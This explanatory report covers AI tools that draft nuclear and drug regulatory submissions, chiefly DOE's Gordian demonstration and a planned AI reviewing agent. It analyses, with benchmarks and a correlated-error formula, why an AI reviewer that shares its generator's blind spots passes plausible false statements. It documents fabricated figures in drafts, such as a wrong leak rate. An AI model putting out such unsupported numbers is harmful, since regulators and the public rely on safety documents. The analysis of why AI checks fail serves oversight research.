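# AI Review of AI-Written Regulatory Submissions

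## How AI came to write and review regulatory submissions

Before a company may run a nuclear reactor or sell a drug, it has to persuade a regulator that the product or facility is safe, largely through a written submission that can run to thousands of pages. Companies and government laboratories now draft parts of these submissions with AI, and some plan to have a second AI system check the draft before it is sent. The US Department of Energy (DOE) made a clear public statement of such a plan on 26 March 2026.

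The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the New York company Everstar, had turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licensing text in one day, a job that typically takes a team of people four to six weeks. Idaho National Laboratory, Argonne National Laboratory and Microsoft took part. The department said the next step would be a "reviewing agent", another AI system that would compare AI-written documents with the guidance of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, and "validate that they are ready for submittal". The value of this check depends on how well the second system catches the first system's mistakes.

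### The documents and their readers

The central document in a reactor application is the safety analysis report. In it, the applicant describes the plant and its site, works out what could go wrong and what would follow, and argues that the design keeps the consequences within legal limits. Engineers at the company and its contractors write the report over months or years from design descriptions, calculations and test reports (the source documents). NRC staff then review it, traditionally with a different technical branch reading each chapter. When they find a gap or a contradiction, they send a formal request for additional information, which the applicant must answer.

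NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application to certify a small reactor design, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC's review involved over 250,000 staff hours and about two million pages of documentation. Not all of this work was writing. NuScale changed its design during the review, and engineers and regulators had to revisit finished work after each change.

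Guidance is the regulator's published account of what a submission should contain and how staff will judge it. Regulations bind the applicant, but an applicant may depart from guidance by showing that the design meets the regulation some other way. For research and test reactors, the main guidance is the NRC's NUREG-1537, which sets out the required topics section by section. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear describe a drafting tool they developed around it at Idaho National Laboratory. Software can look for two faults they describe: an omitted topic, which delays the review, and any discrepancy in a value between sections (such as the reactor's rated power), which triggers a request for additional information.

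DOE authorizes demonstration and test reactors itself, through a separate process, and requires a documented safety analysis in its own format. The preliminary version covers the safety systems, hazards and possible accidents of the plant as designed. A fuller version follows before the finished plant starts operating. A developer who demonstrates a reactor under DOE and then wants to sell it commercially must present much of the same material again, rearranged to fit the NRC's requirements. Gordian's task in March was to do this rearranging.

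### Language models, retrieval and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It responds to a request by producing likely text, one word or part of a word at a time. A safety report produced this way has the right headings and tone and plausible numbers, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that a number is correct for the plant in question. Mandelli and colleagues list the usual failures. The model makes plausible but false statements, cites standards or values that are not in the evidence, and leaves out required topics without any indication. Their test case, a small research reactor at Idaho State University, has no emergency core cooling system, but they warn that a model drawing on general NRC guidance may describe one anyway.

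The common remedy is retrieval. Software cuts the source documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each section of the report, it finds the passages closest to the topic and gives them to the model, with instructions to write from them and cite them. A query about primary coolant pressure can find a paragraph on the operating conditions of the reactor coolant system, even if the paragraph never uses that phrase. Retrieval makes invention less likely, and the citations show a human reader where to check the text. But the search can miss relevant passages, and the model can still misread the ones it receives.

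An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It can use tools such as a search function or a calculation program. An agent that drafts a submission is a generator. A reviewer agent receives the draft, instructions and a standard to check it against, and either passes the draft or sends it back. Developers can use the same language model for both roles and change only the instructions. Reviewer agents were available before DOE announced its plan. The Microsoft tool in Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a case study at Idaho, already included both writing and review agents.

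### What Gordian produced

The reactor in the March demonstration exists only as a generic design by DOE's National Reactor Innovation Center, and no company was waiting for a licence. DOE had referred to the output only as "sections", but Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identified it as chapter 5 of an application. The tool worked from three sets of documents written by human experts: the safety analysis for the whole Idaho site, the preliminary analysis for the generic reactor, and the safety analysis for a test facility that will house small experimental reactors. It could also consult the NRC's public document database and the federal regulations.

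Experts also wrote what DOE calls "skill modules", which are instructions for the AI at each step. They limit it to statements it can cite, define how DOE material maps onto NRC requirements, and specify what each section must contain. They also include self-checks, so the draft had already been through one layer of automatic checking before anyone read it, and the reviewing agent would add another.

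A human expert then evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. DOE's announcement praised the "quality, rigor, and depth" of the result, but a DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had found it consistent with what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document". Engineers use "Revision 0" for the first issue of a document, which later revisions correct. The two descriptions are compatible if DOE meant that the document was good for a first draft. DOE did not say how many errors the expert found or how long the evaluation took. The one day therefore covers only the time to produce a draft, and the saving over four to six weeks is hard to work out. Citing a study by the innovation center, DOE also said that writing and review time could both be cut by as much as half. A paper by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues uses nearly the same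 words to describe the potential of a method they were about to evaluate.

The spokesperson named one technical weakness, Gordian's trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. An operating range is the band within which operators intend to keep a temperature or pressure from day to day. A safety limit is a value the plant must not pass, because beyond it the designers can no longer guarantee that the barriers will hold in the radioactive material. The gap between the two is the margin for faults, slow instruments and human error. A report that presents the limit as the top of the operating range leaves out that margin.

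This mistake is awkward for a tool that relies on citations. The limit and the range share a name and a unit, and may well appear in the same paragraph of the source. A sentence that confuses them can correctly cite a genuine passage, and its number will be a real one for that reactor.

Gordian did better at finding gaps. Preliminary analyses are incomplete by nature, and the tool identified information missing from the DOE documents that an NRC application would need. The spokesperson regarded this as an advantage over human review, where inconsistencies between sources can remain after several rounds. That seems plausible, although DOE did not report how many gaps the tool missed.

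Everstar had customers before the demonstration. In its launch notice for an earlier Gordian product, Everstar (2025) advertised an 80% cut in the time needed to draft licence amendment requests, and Everstar (2026) lists reactor developers, national laboratories and large utilities among its users. These are a vendor's claims, and Everstar does not explain how it arrived at the 80% figure, but they suggest that AI drafting has already spread beyond government trials.

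### The planned chain, and whether the reviewer exists

In the process DOE has in mind, an error by the AI generator could get past the AI reviewer. Suppose the source documents give two temperatures for a reactor's fuel, the top of the normal operating range and a higher safety limit. The system retrieves the paragraph that contains both, but the generator writes that the reactor normally operates up to the higher temperature and cites the paragraph. The reviewer agent compares the section with NRC guidance and finds the required topic, with a value, a unit and a reference. If the agent also has access to the source paragraph, it may detect the error, but it may equally misread the paragraph in the same way as the generator and pass the section.

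A human expert then reads the long document, which an AI system has already marked as ready, and the applicant submits it. The NRC's staff read it last, and they also use AI. An NRC official credits AI with shortening reviews, as Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

DOE's stated principle is that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate, and its nuclear office told Nuclear News that it wants to move experts' work from drafting to refining and reviewing. The department did not say whether the expert would read every page after the agent had passed it or only the passages the agent had flagged. It also did not say whether the agent would use the same language model as Gordian, or whether it would see the source documents as well as the guidance. Along with the agent, DOE promised a benchmarking rubric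 that would give a "confidence grade" for Gordian's performance.

There is little public sign that the reviewing agent has moved beyond planning. In April DOE described a near-term priority as a dedicated review tool to document and resolve discrepancies. This could be the same system or a second one, since finding discrepancies between documents is a different task from checking a draft against guidance. The department also planned a pilot with approved safety analyses from willing developers, which would need a more secure computing environment than the demonstration, and was pursuing a formal working group with the NRC. *DOE:NE Regulatory Framework Modernization* (Grabaskas and Renevitz, 2026), a set of slides posted in June, is the latest account of the work. It lists a collaboration with Everstar and reactor vendors to prepare an example application but does not mention a reviewing agent.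 As of early December 2026, no test results for such an agent appear to be public.

Such a reviewer might work like the checks in the drafting tool of Mandelli and colleagues. The tool scores how closely each sentence of a draft resembles the retrieved passages, and flags any sentence whose best score is below 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. A second instance of a language model can then judge whether the passages support the flagged sentences. Its verdicts go into a log, which the applicant may submit to show that the draft has had "independent review".

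Calling this check "independent" overstates it, because the second model gets its evidence from the same retrieval step as the first and examines only what the similarity score has picked out. A sentence that replaces a limit with a range might never reach the second model, since it would probably resemble its source closely, using the same terms and one of the same numbers. The tool also checks separately for values that differ between sections, which would help if another chapter gave the correct temperature.

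### Why convert DOE documents at all

The pressure to use AI comes from a deadline in Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to finish reviews of new reactors within 18 months. Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) describes deals between laboratories and AI companies that followed within weeks. Idaho National Laboratory was to use a Microsoft tool for safety reports. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was helping the start-up Atomic Canyon train a model on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents. Oak Ridge's director told Axios that people would still do the final validation.

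The same order called for a faster path for designs that DOE or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) had already tested. The NRC proposed a rule for this path on 2 April 2026, a week after the Gordian announcement, and announced the final version on 22 October. According to the agency's release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC received 136 comments and, in response, clarified in the final text that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

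The rule lets an applicant cite a prior authorization to show that a design can perform its safety functions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* explains that the rule also requires the applicant to identify how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations and to address any change in the design, its functioning, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind its safety case.

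The first duty is the kind of mapping Gordian performed, and the rule makes a tool that does it quickly more valuable. The old documents are a poor guide for the second duty because they describe the demonstration reactor, and the NRC needs to know how the commercial plant differs from it. A generator that works mainly from the DOE analysis could repeat an assumption that no longer holds and cite a source for it.

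There is some dispute over how closely the NRC will review carried-over material. Under the executive order, the agency should concentrate on new risks and not revisit those the earlier process has addressed. The NRC says it will evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. Reuters noted in *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) that critics already thought the administration was weakening the agency's independence. If the NRC follows the order in practice, there would be fewer new readers at the final stage to catch mistakes made in the DOE analysis or during conversion.

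On 23 November the NRC followed up with staff guidance for applicants who take this route. The guidance is a voluntary roadmap to the agency's requirements and covers only selected foundational areas, Headwaters Wire reported in *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026). A reviewer agent would therefore have a more specific text to check submissions against than it had in March, though still a partial one.

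### Drug submissions

Drug makers have a similar paperwork burden. For each clinical trial behind a new medicine, medical writers prepare a clinical study report, which explains how the company ran the trial and what happened to the patients. International guidance fixes much of the layout, and a good part of the text puts statistical tables into words, so the work suits a language model for the same reasons that a reactor chapter does. The Danish company Novo Nordisk has used Anthropic's Claude models to draft such reports. Delay is also costly for drug makers. According to Dave and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration approves fewer than 18% of generic drug applications at the first attempt, though poor drafting can explain only part of that. The characteristic errors are also the same, such as copying a real count of side effects from the wrong column of a real table.

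### The Fission Stack objection

About a week after the DOE announcement, the newsletter The Fission Stack discussed the sentence about the reviewing agent in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* The author, who signs as fissionstack, observed that "an agent, not a person" would judge readiness. Despite its title, the essay calls the arrangement "probably fine" because Gordian appears to be a narrow tool without lasting memory or freedom to act by itself, the reviewing agent will probably be limited in the same way, and the human expert at the end does real work. The author thinks DOE is right to pursue such tools.

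The essay objects that outsiders have to take all this on trust. It compares the case with nuclear material accountancy, the system by which operators track uranium and plutonium. If a break in the records means that operators can no longer vouch for where the material has been, work stops until they have re-established the count. AI systems that write safety documents have no equivalent. The author expects an NRC reviewer to ask eventually which version of the model wrote a section, whether anyone has changed the tool's configuration since, and whether someone can independently verify the reviewing agent's outputs. The essay argues that nobody currently has a formal basis for answering. It warns that a later system with more autonomy and less human oversight could gradually take Gordian's place, and that no existing framework would reveal the change before an application was submitted.

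DOE has since answered some of this. The 2 April account in Nuclear News describes the source documents, the retrieval step and the expert instructions, but does not identify the language model or its version. As a remedy, the essay proposes a register of each AI system's identity, capabilities and history. This would deal well with the reviewer's first two questions, but less well with the third. Complete records would show which agent passed the chapter with the wrong temperature and what instructions it had, but would not correct the error.

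The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not seem inclined to build a separate regulatory system for AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI* explains that the NRC does not regulate AI as a standalone technology and looks instead at how people use it within activities the agency already oversees. The NRC's analysis found its existing framework generally sufficient, though some areas need clarification. Under this approach, an applicant is responsible for a chapter that Gordian drafted just as it is for one that its engineers wrote.

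## What a check against regulatory guidance can and cannot find

The Department of Energy plans to have its reviewer agent compare AI-written drafts with NRC guidance. NRC staff write that guidance for all applicants of a certain kind, so it contains few facts about any particular plant. With only the guidance and the draft, an agent can detect that a chapter has no section on how much the containment building may leak. If the section gives the wrong leak rate, the agent has nothing to check the number against.

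Some requirements in the underlying regulation are easy to check and others are hard. Carte (2024), an NRC technical reviewer, quotes the main clauses in *NRC R&D Grants*. An applicant for a construction permit has to supply the plant's principal design criteria and the materials, general arrangement and approximate dimensions of its parts. Anyone can check whether a draft includes a dimension. But the same clause requires enough detail for "reasonable assurance" that the final design will have "adequate margin for safety". To judge that, a reviewer needs to know what the parts can withstand and whether the engineers calculated the loads on them correctly. A draft that only asserts an adequate margin in the right place looks much like one that shows the margin is adequate.

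Much of the NRC's correspondence with applicants seems to concern questions of substance. Dave and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,236 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 69% were answers to requests for additional information. Applicants most often resolved these requests by providing analysis or revising a section. The categories are rough, but they suggest that a search for missing topics would anticipate only some of the regulator's questions.

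### Six kinds of error

The table sorts the errors a submission can contain by what a checker would need in order to find them.

| Error | What guidance alone can reveal | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing section | Usually the whole error, if the guidance lists the topic | Knowledge of the plant, where the topic may not apply |
| Statement the sources do not support | At most a missing citation | The source documents |
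| Wrong number | A missing unit, or a value outside a published limit | The source documents, or a recalculation |
| Faulty analysis | A missing step or an unaccepted method | A recalculation with verified inputs |
| Fact from another design | Very little | The source documents and knowledge of the plant |
| Omitted hazard | Only a hazard the guidance names | Knowledge of the plant and its site |

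Checking a submission against guidance can reveal missing sections, but it can also produce false alarms. The NRC's older licensing framework was developed around large water-cooled reactors, and a small gas-cooled reactor may not have the equipment that a listed topic covers. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether a missing section is a mistake.

Unsupported statements are harder to find because they can read well. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) reports four types of failure in tests of language models on reactor licence amendments. The search retrieved the wrong document, the model did not verify that the source text was accurate, the model used its own knowledge in place of the retrieved text, or it invented something. Checking a draft against guidance would expose none of these directly. Checking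 it against the source documents would expose an invention, but not an error that the draft repeats from those documents.

An AI checker can also fail when it has the sources. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from ten publications and asked a model to check the entries. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted all 40 cells in the columns and rows they had swapped, and cited page numbers to support them. Taking a side-effect count from the wrong column of a clinical trial table is the same kind of mistake as swapping columns.

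Checking an analysis against guidance can show that the applicant skipped a required step or used a method the staff have not accepted. If an engineer put the wrong pressure into an accepted method, the analysis will still contain all the required steps, so the checker has to repeat the calculation and find out where the pressure came from.

Language models have particular difficulty noticing omitted hazards. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. Models that were good at spotting additions did much worse on omissions, even with the original and edited versions side by side. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, puts the average drop at 56.9%. The proposed explanation is that models attend to the words in front of them, and missing text leaves no words to attend to. Models did substantially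 better when a marker showed where text was missing.

A list of required hazards should help in much the same way, because the agent can check the draft for each one. In one example from the clinical study, an AI judge that read the note as a whole passed a version with a missing fact, while a procedure that checked each fact separately found the omission. But the agent can only check for hazards that somebody has listed. If a reactor uses an unusual coolant or stands near an unusual facility, the relevant hazard may appear in neither the guidance nor the draft.

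### The Idaho case study

In February 2026 Sinha Roy and colleagues reported on a Microsoft tool that had drafted one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis at Idaho National Laboratory. The chapter describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. The plant is a test facility for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, and the study used a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor.

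The tool's orchestrator assigns tasks to a research agent that searches the source documents, a writing agent that drafts the text and a review agent that reviews it. The team ran the tool on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the only text model permitted in Idaho's deployment. The model that converted source documents for searching could not process tables or images, which contained many of the plant's parameters.

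For comparison, the team gave the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Claude (Sonnet 4.6), and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool, GPT-4o | ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 | Claude, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
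| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

ChatGPT lost marks for leaving out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when a measurement goes outside set limits. The Microsoft tool described the system only in general terms. Claude's more detailed passage received full marks, but an NRC reader might question why it says the system acts when two out of four signals agree, then describes three independent channels. The design documents may explain this, but the quoted passage does not.

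Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool and found details that belonged to other reactors. The draft mentioned boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, neither of which this reactor's safety case relies on. It also gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum the facility can host. One analyst suspected that the model was generalizing from larger gas-cooled reactors. A check against general guidance could well count these passages in the draft's favour, since a reviewer agent looking for a section on emergency cooling would find one.

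The analysts also complained that sections tended to restate what they were supposed to contain. This is hard for a guidance check to deal with, because a paraphrase of a requirement closely matches the requirement. Elsewhere they found few numerical parameters, as well as leftover instructions, first-person comments and pieces of conversation between the agents. A limit on the number of turns had cut some of those conversations short.

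Some of the invented content depended on the relevance threshold, the score a passage must exceed for the tool to retrieve it. When the team set the threshold at 20%, the draft included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which are common at nuclear sites but had no clear basis in the source documents. At 100%, the draft stayed closer to its sources but left out specifics such as the wind and snow loads.

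Despite these faults, the analysts estimated that the draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. The people who operated the tool were not nuclear safety specialists and wrote the prompts without the analysts' help, which makes the estimate more impressive and may explain some of the faults. But the estimate is a judgement about one first draft. Later in the report, Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving "demonstrated", which is too strong without a measurement of how long it took to finish the document.

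### The leak rate, worked through

Operators test a containment building by sealing it, raising the pressure inside and measuring how fast air escapes. The Idaho design document sets a limit of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second (cc/s) at 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The Microsoft tool wrote that total leakage would be below 10,500 cc/s at the same pressure, a figure that no source document supported.

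Suppose the guidance requires an applicant to state the maximum leak rate and the test pressure. The reviewer agent looks for a limit, a unit and a pressure, and finds all three. It would find the same three in the correct sentence, so both sentences pass. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from the pass:

odds that the sentence is true after a pass = odds before × P(pass if true) ÷ P(pass if false)

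If true and false sentences are equally likely to pass, the last two terms cancel and the odds do not change. The agent has confirmed that the draft states a leak rate, but the reader has learned nothing about whether the rate is right. Gordian's confusion of safety limits with operating ranges could pass the same way.

A building that leaked 8,000 cc/s in a test would fail the real limit of 5,500 cc/s but pass the drafted limit of 10,500. If the accident analysis assumed the real limit and the operator worked to the drafted one, the analysis could understate the leakage by nearly half.

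Guidance could expose the mistake if it set a numerical ceiling below 10,500 cc/s or required the limit to match the one in the accident analysis. In the second case, an agent with both chapters could see that the numbers differed, but not which was correct. Otherwise, the agent needs the design document, which makes the comparison simple.

The example shows that a false sentence can meet a requirement, whichever model wrote it. It is much weaker evidence about reviewer agents. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not show that the review agent examined this passage, so we cannot say that it missed the error. The tool's feature for validating a whole document was not working. GPT-4o was already old and due to be retired from the government cloud the following month. Both newer models gave the leak rate correctly.

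The chatbots also did not use the Microsoft tool's retrieval system, so the wrong number could have come from the old model, poor retrieval or both. The study covers one chapter about a hypothetical reactor, written in a new format with no public examples for comparison. The team describe their evaluation as qualitative.

### Errors in a drug application

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed counts for drug submissions. The researchers tested AutoIND, a drafting tool from the company Weave, on two past applications by the drug maker Takeda to begin human trials. The tool, running on GPT-4 Turbo, summarized about 30,000 pages of laboratory and animal studies. It took 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for the other, compared with an estimated 100 hours each by hand.

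An experienced regulatory writer scored the tool's drafts and found them mostly faithful to the reports, but with a great deal left out. Correctness was above 89% in every part, while completeness in the toxicology summaries was only 32% for the first application and 59% for the second.

A guidance check should find many of these omissions. About 35% of the summaries lacked essential elements of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group. Where laboratory rules required a dose-formulation analysis, which tests whether the preparation given to the animals contained the intended amount of drug, every summary omitted it. The tool also assigned a "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose that causes no detectable harm, to studies done outside a living animal, where the term does not apply. A check might find this error too.

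Finding other mistakes would require the study reports, because the incorrect statements have the form that a reviewer expects. The tool mixed up onsets of 7 and 11 hours, described a decrease as an increase, and wrote that effects grew with the dose when the data showed no such relationship.

Eser and colleagues report "no critical regulatory errors", but their results describe both of the examples they give when defining a critical error, a wrongly attributed no-effect level and the omission of a mandatory dose-formulation analysis. A single assessor did the scoring, and nearly all the authors held shares in one of the two companies. The headline finding is therefore hard to accept as it stands, although the detailed error lists are candid and useful.

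A later account of the deployment (HLTH, 2026) puts the fidelity of Weave's platform to the source reports at 95%. If that means 95% of statements match the source, a summary with 400 statements would still contain 20 that do not.

### How many errors AI checkers find

The Idaho and AutoIND studies examined drafts. To test a reviewer, researchers plant errors in documents, then count how many it finds and how many of its warnings are false.

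*Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to what DOE has in mind. The researchers planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards and had 14 language models review the documents against official drafting rules. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) describes a similar check on 10,841 sentences from patents, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compares language models with older software. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers planted 90 mistakes in AI research papers and separately verified 316 of the checker's warnings by hand.

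| Documents and checker | Share of errors found | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese standards, best single model | 52% | No plain figure |
| Chinese standards, best team of agents | 73% | No plain figure |
| Chinese standards, human reviewers | 83% | No plain figure |
| Patent sentences | 100% | 9% |
| Privacy policies, best language model | 93% | 7% |
| Privacy policies, older software | 84% | 27% |
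| AI research papers | 60% | 17% |

The results vary widely by kind of error. A checker can often judge a patent sentence from its own wording. In the Chinese standards, the best models found about three quarters of the errors in document structure and four fifths of those in scope. They found only about 42% of the wrong uses of "shall", "should" and "may", and at best 26% of the terms that conflicted with their definitions. A checker could detect all these errors from the document and the rules, without a design file. A check limited to the same materials would presumably do much worse at catching a plausible but wrong leak rate.

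Wang and colleagues' figures could be too low, because a model had to name the right section, category and type of error to get credit and may have detected more errors than its score shows. They could also be too high, because a language model helped to write the planted errors, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that errors made this way may be unusually easy for other language models to detect.

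False alarms are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues include them in a composite score but penalize them lightly. The documents contained an average of 15 real errors. A reviewer that raised 100 unnecessary warnings on one document would exhaust human readers, but under their formula it would lose only 7.5% of its score for that document.

A checker with a low false alarm rate can also give mostly false warnings if few sentences break a rule. The patent checker wrongly flagged about 0.5% of compliant sentences. Its published rates imply that roughly one sentence in twenty broke a rule, so most of its warnings were right. If only one sentence in a thousand broke a rule, as one would hope in a nearly finished submission, the same checker would give about five false warnings for every true one.

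*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found that off-the-shelf language models also judge form better than truth when they assess engineering requirements, the statements of what a system must do. The models almost always missed problems with correctness, and repeated runs made little difference. Their results on completeness varied widely between runs. They did better at judging whether a requirement was ambiguous or followed the expected form, but they still missed many defects.

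In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. They asked ten models and a team of legal experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely each excerpt was to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. Some other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the median and only 1.7% below it. GPT-4o, the model in the Idaho tool, rated excerpts almost half a point too high on average, and telling it to be harsh reduced this bias but worsened its other results.

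The good results deserve some weight, since checking a document against a law is a substantial task. But the systems in the excerpts did not exist, and neither the models nor the lawyers had test records to check whether a description was true. Their agreement therefore concerns only what the document claims.

Some tests cannot provide an error rate. In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) used GPT-4o to review clinical trials' statistical plans against guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. They used ChatGPT and Grok to assess its output, so mistakes the models share could have gone unnoticed.

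### Where guidance checks do well

A checker can be worth running even if it misses some errors. Blue Wave AI Labs, a vendor whose slides Carte includes in his presentation, reports that about 90% of documents had at least one error in formatting or in numbers that should agree. About 15% had at least one "validity error". These are a vendor's figures, but they fit the common experience that long documents accumulate small faults. Software can compare every value and cross-reference without fatigue.

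A model can sometimes also correct a technical error if the right answer is public knowledge. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers used two models to audit 28 cancer treatment guidelines and found a median of 16.5 language errors per document, as well as mistakes in the formula for a leukaemia risk score that could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. A model can learn a published formula in training, and it could likewise recognize a misquoted NRC limit or a wrong unit conversion. The leak rate of one building at Idaho is much less likely to be in its training data.

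AI systems can also find information in a large safety report. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) describes an agent that correctly answered 81.5% of 200 questions about NuScale's safety report. Its developers attribute most of the failures to differences in wording and put the rate of serious failures at 4.5%. This is encouraging for a system that must locate the passage relevant to each requirement, though answering questions is easier than finding faults nobody has pointed out.

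The agent must also understand the rules. In *Sino-US-DrugQA*, four models correctly answered between 83% and 86% of questions about American and Chinese drug regulation, but did worse on questions that required comparing the two countries. Converting a DOE analysis for the NRC involves a similar comparison. Mapes and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested could score 100% on questions about a licensing document, but slight changes to a prompt produced wrong answers. A developer could guard against this by asking about each requirement several times in different words and sending any conflicting answers to a person.

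## Why two checkers with shared errors catch less than expected

The number of errors that survive an AI review depends on how many the generator makes and how many of those the reviewer accepts:

errors left = generator's error rate × P(reviewer accepts a statement, given that it is wrong)

If a generator gets 20 of 400 statements wrong and the reviewer accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, two errors remain. If the reviewer accepts half of them, ten remain.

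The second factor is the reviewer's false acceptance rate, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. If 95% of the statements in a draft are right, a reviewer that passed every statement would be 95% accurate but catch no errors.

Tests with planted errors give a closer estimate of the share of a generator's errors that a reviewer will miss. But researchers choose which errors to plant, while in actual use the reviewer has to catch the errors its generator makes. A generator tends to go wrong where the source is ambiguous or the wrong answer is plausible, and the reviewer may well go wrong in the same places. For example, a reviewer that misses 5% of planted errors could miss 25% of the generator's errors.

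### The false-agreement formula

Suppose each fact in a submission has one plausible wrong version, such as a safety limit in place of the top of an operating range. The generator writes the wrong version for a share p1 of the facts. If shown the wrong version of every fact, the reviewer would accept a share p2 of them. False agreement, FA, is the share of facts for which the generator writes the wrong version and the reviewer accepts it.

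To calculate it, score each mistake as 1 and each correct judgement as 0. The two scores multiply to 1 only when both systems go wrong, so the average of the product is FA. The covariance of the scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is FA − p1·p2. A score of this kind with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), and the error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

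FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. FA cannot exceed min(p1, p2), because the two systems cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula and the ceiling in this form for two language models judging the same fixed list of false claims. The same algebra applies to a generator and a reviewer, but ρ may differ. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

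The table applies their example error rates, 10% for the generator and 5% for the reviewer, to 1,000 facts and adds a middle case.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Errors left in 1,000 facts | Share of the generator's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | About 2.5% | About 25 | About 25% |
| About 0.69, the highest possible | 5% | 50 | 50% |

A test on planted errors could give this reviewer the same score, a 5% miss rate, in all three cases.

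If the rates are reversed, with the generator wrong on 5% of facts and the reviewer on 10%, false agreement is the same but the review catches a much smaller share of the errors. The generator makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer accepts about half at a correlation of 0.3 and all at the ceiling. A cheaper, weaker reviewer paired with a strong generator may therefore add nothing on the facts the generator got wrong.

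The size of ρ can also mislead, because its maximum depends on the two error rates. With rates of 10% and 1%, the maximum is about 0.30, so a seemingly modest correlation of 0.3 means that the less accurate system makes practically every error that the more accurate one makes.

### What happens as the checkers improve

The correlation term matters most at low error rates, which are what companies that write safety documents aim for. When both systems have the same error rate p, the formula simplifies to FA = p² + ρ·p(1−p). As p falls, p² shrinks much faster than the correlation term. The next table keeps ρ at 0.3.

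| Error rate of each system | False agreement if independent | False agreement at ρ = 0.3 | Share due to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 15.3% | 41% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 73% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 99.7% |

With a constant error correlation of 0.3, cutting both systems' error rates from 1% to 0.1% reduces false agreement only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the errors were independent. This is because the reviewer accepts a given generator error with probability FA/p = p + ρ(1−p), which approaches ρ as p approaches zero. The reviewer therefore still accepts about 30% of the remaining errors, however accurate the two systems become.

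Gorbett and colleagues say that the correlation term is often small compared with the other term, so choosing a less similar checker may help little. That can be true at high error rates. With ρ at 0.3 and two equally accurate systems, the correlation term is smaller only if each system is wrong more than about 23% of the time, and a company is unlikely to submit a safety report with that many errors.

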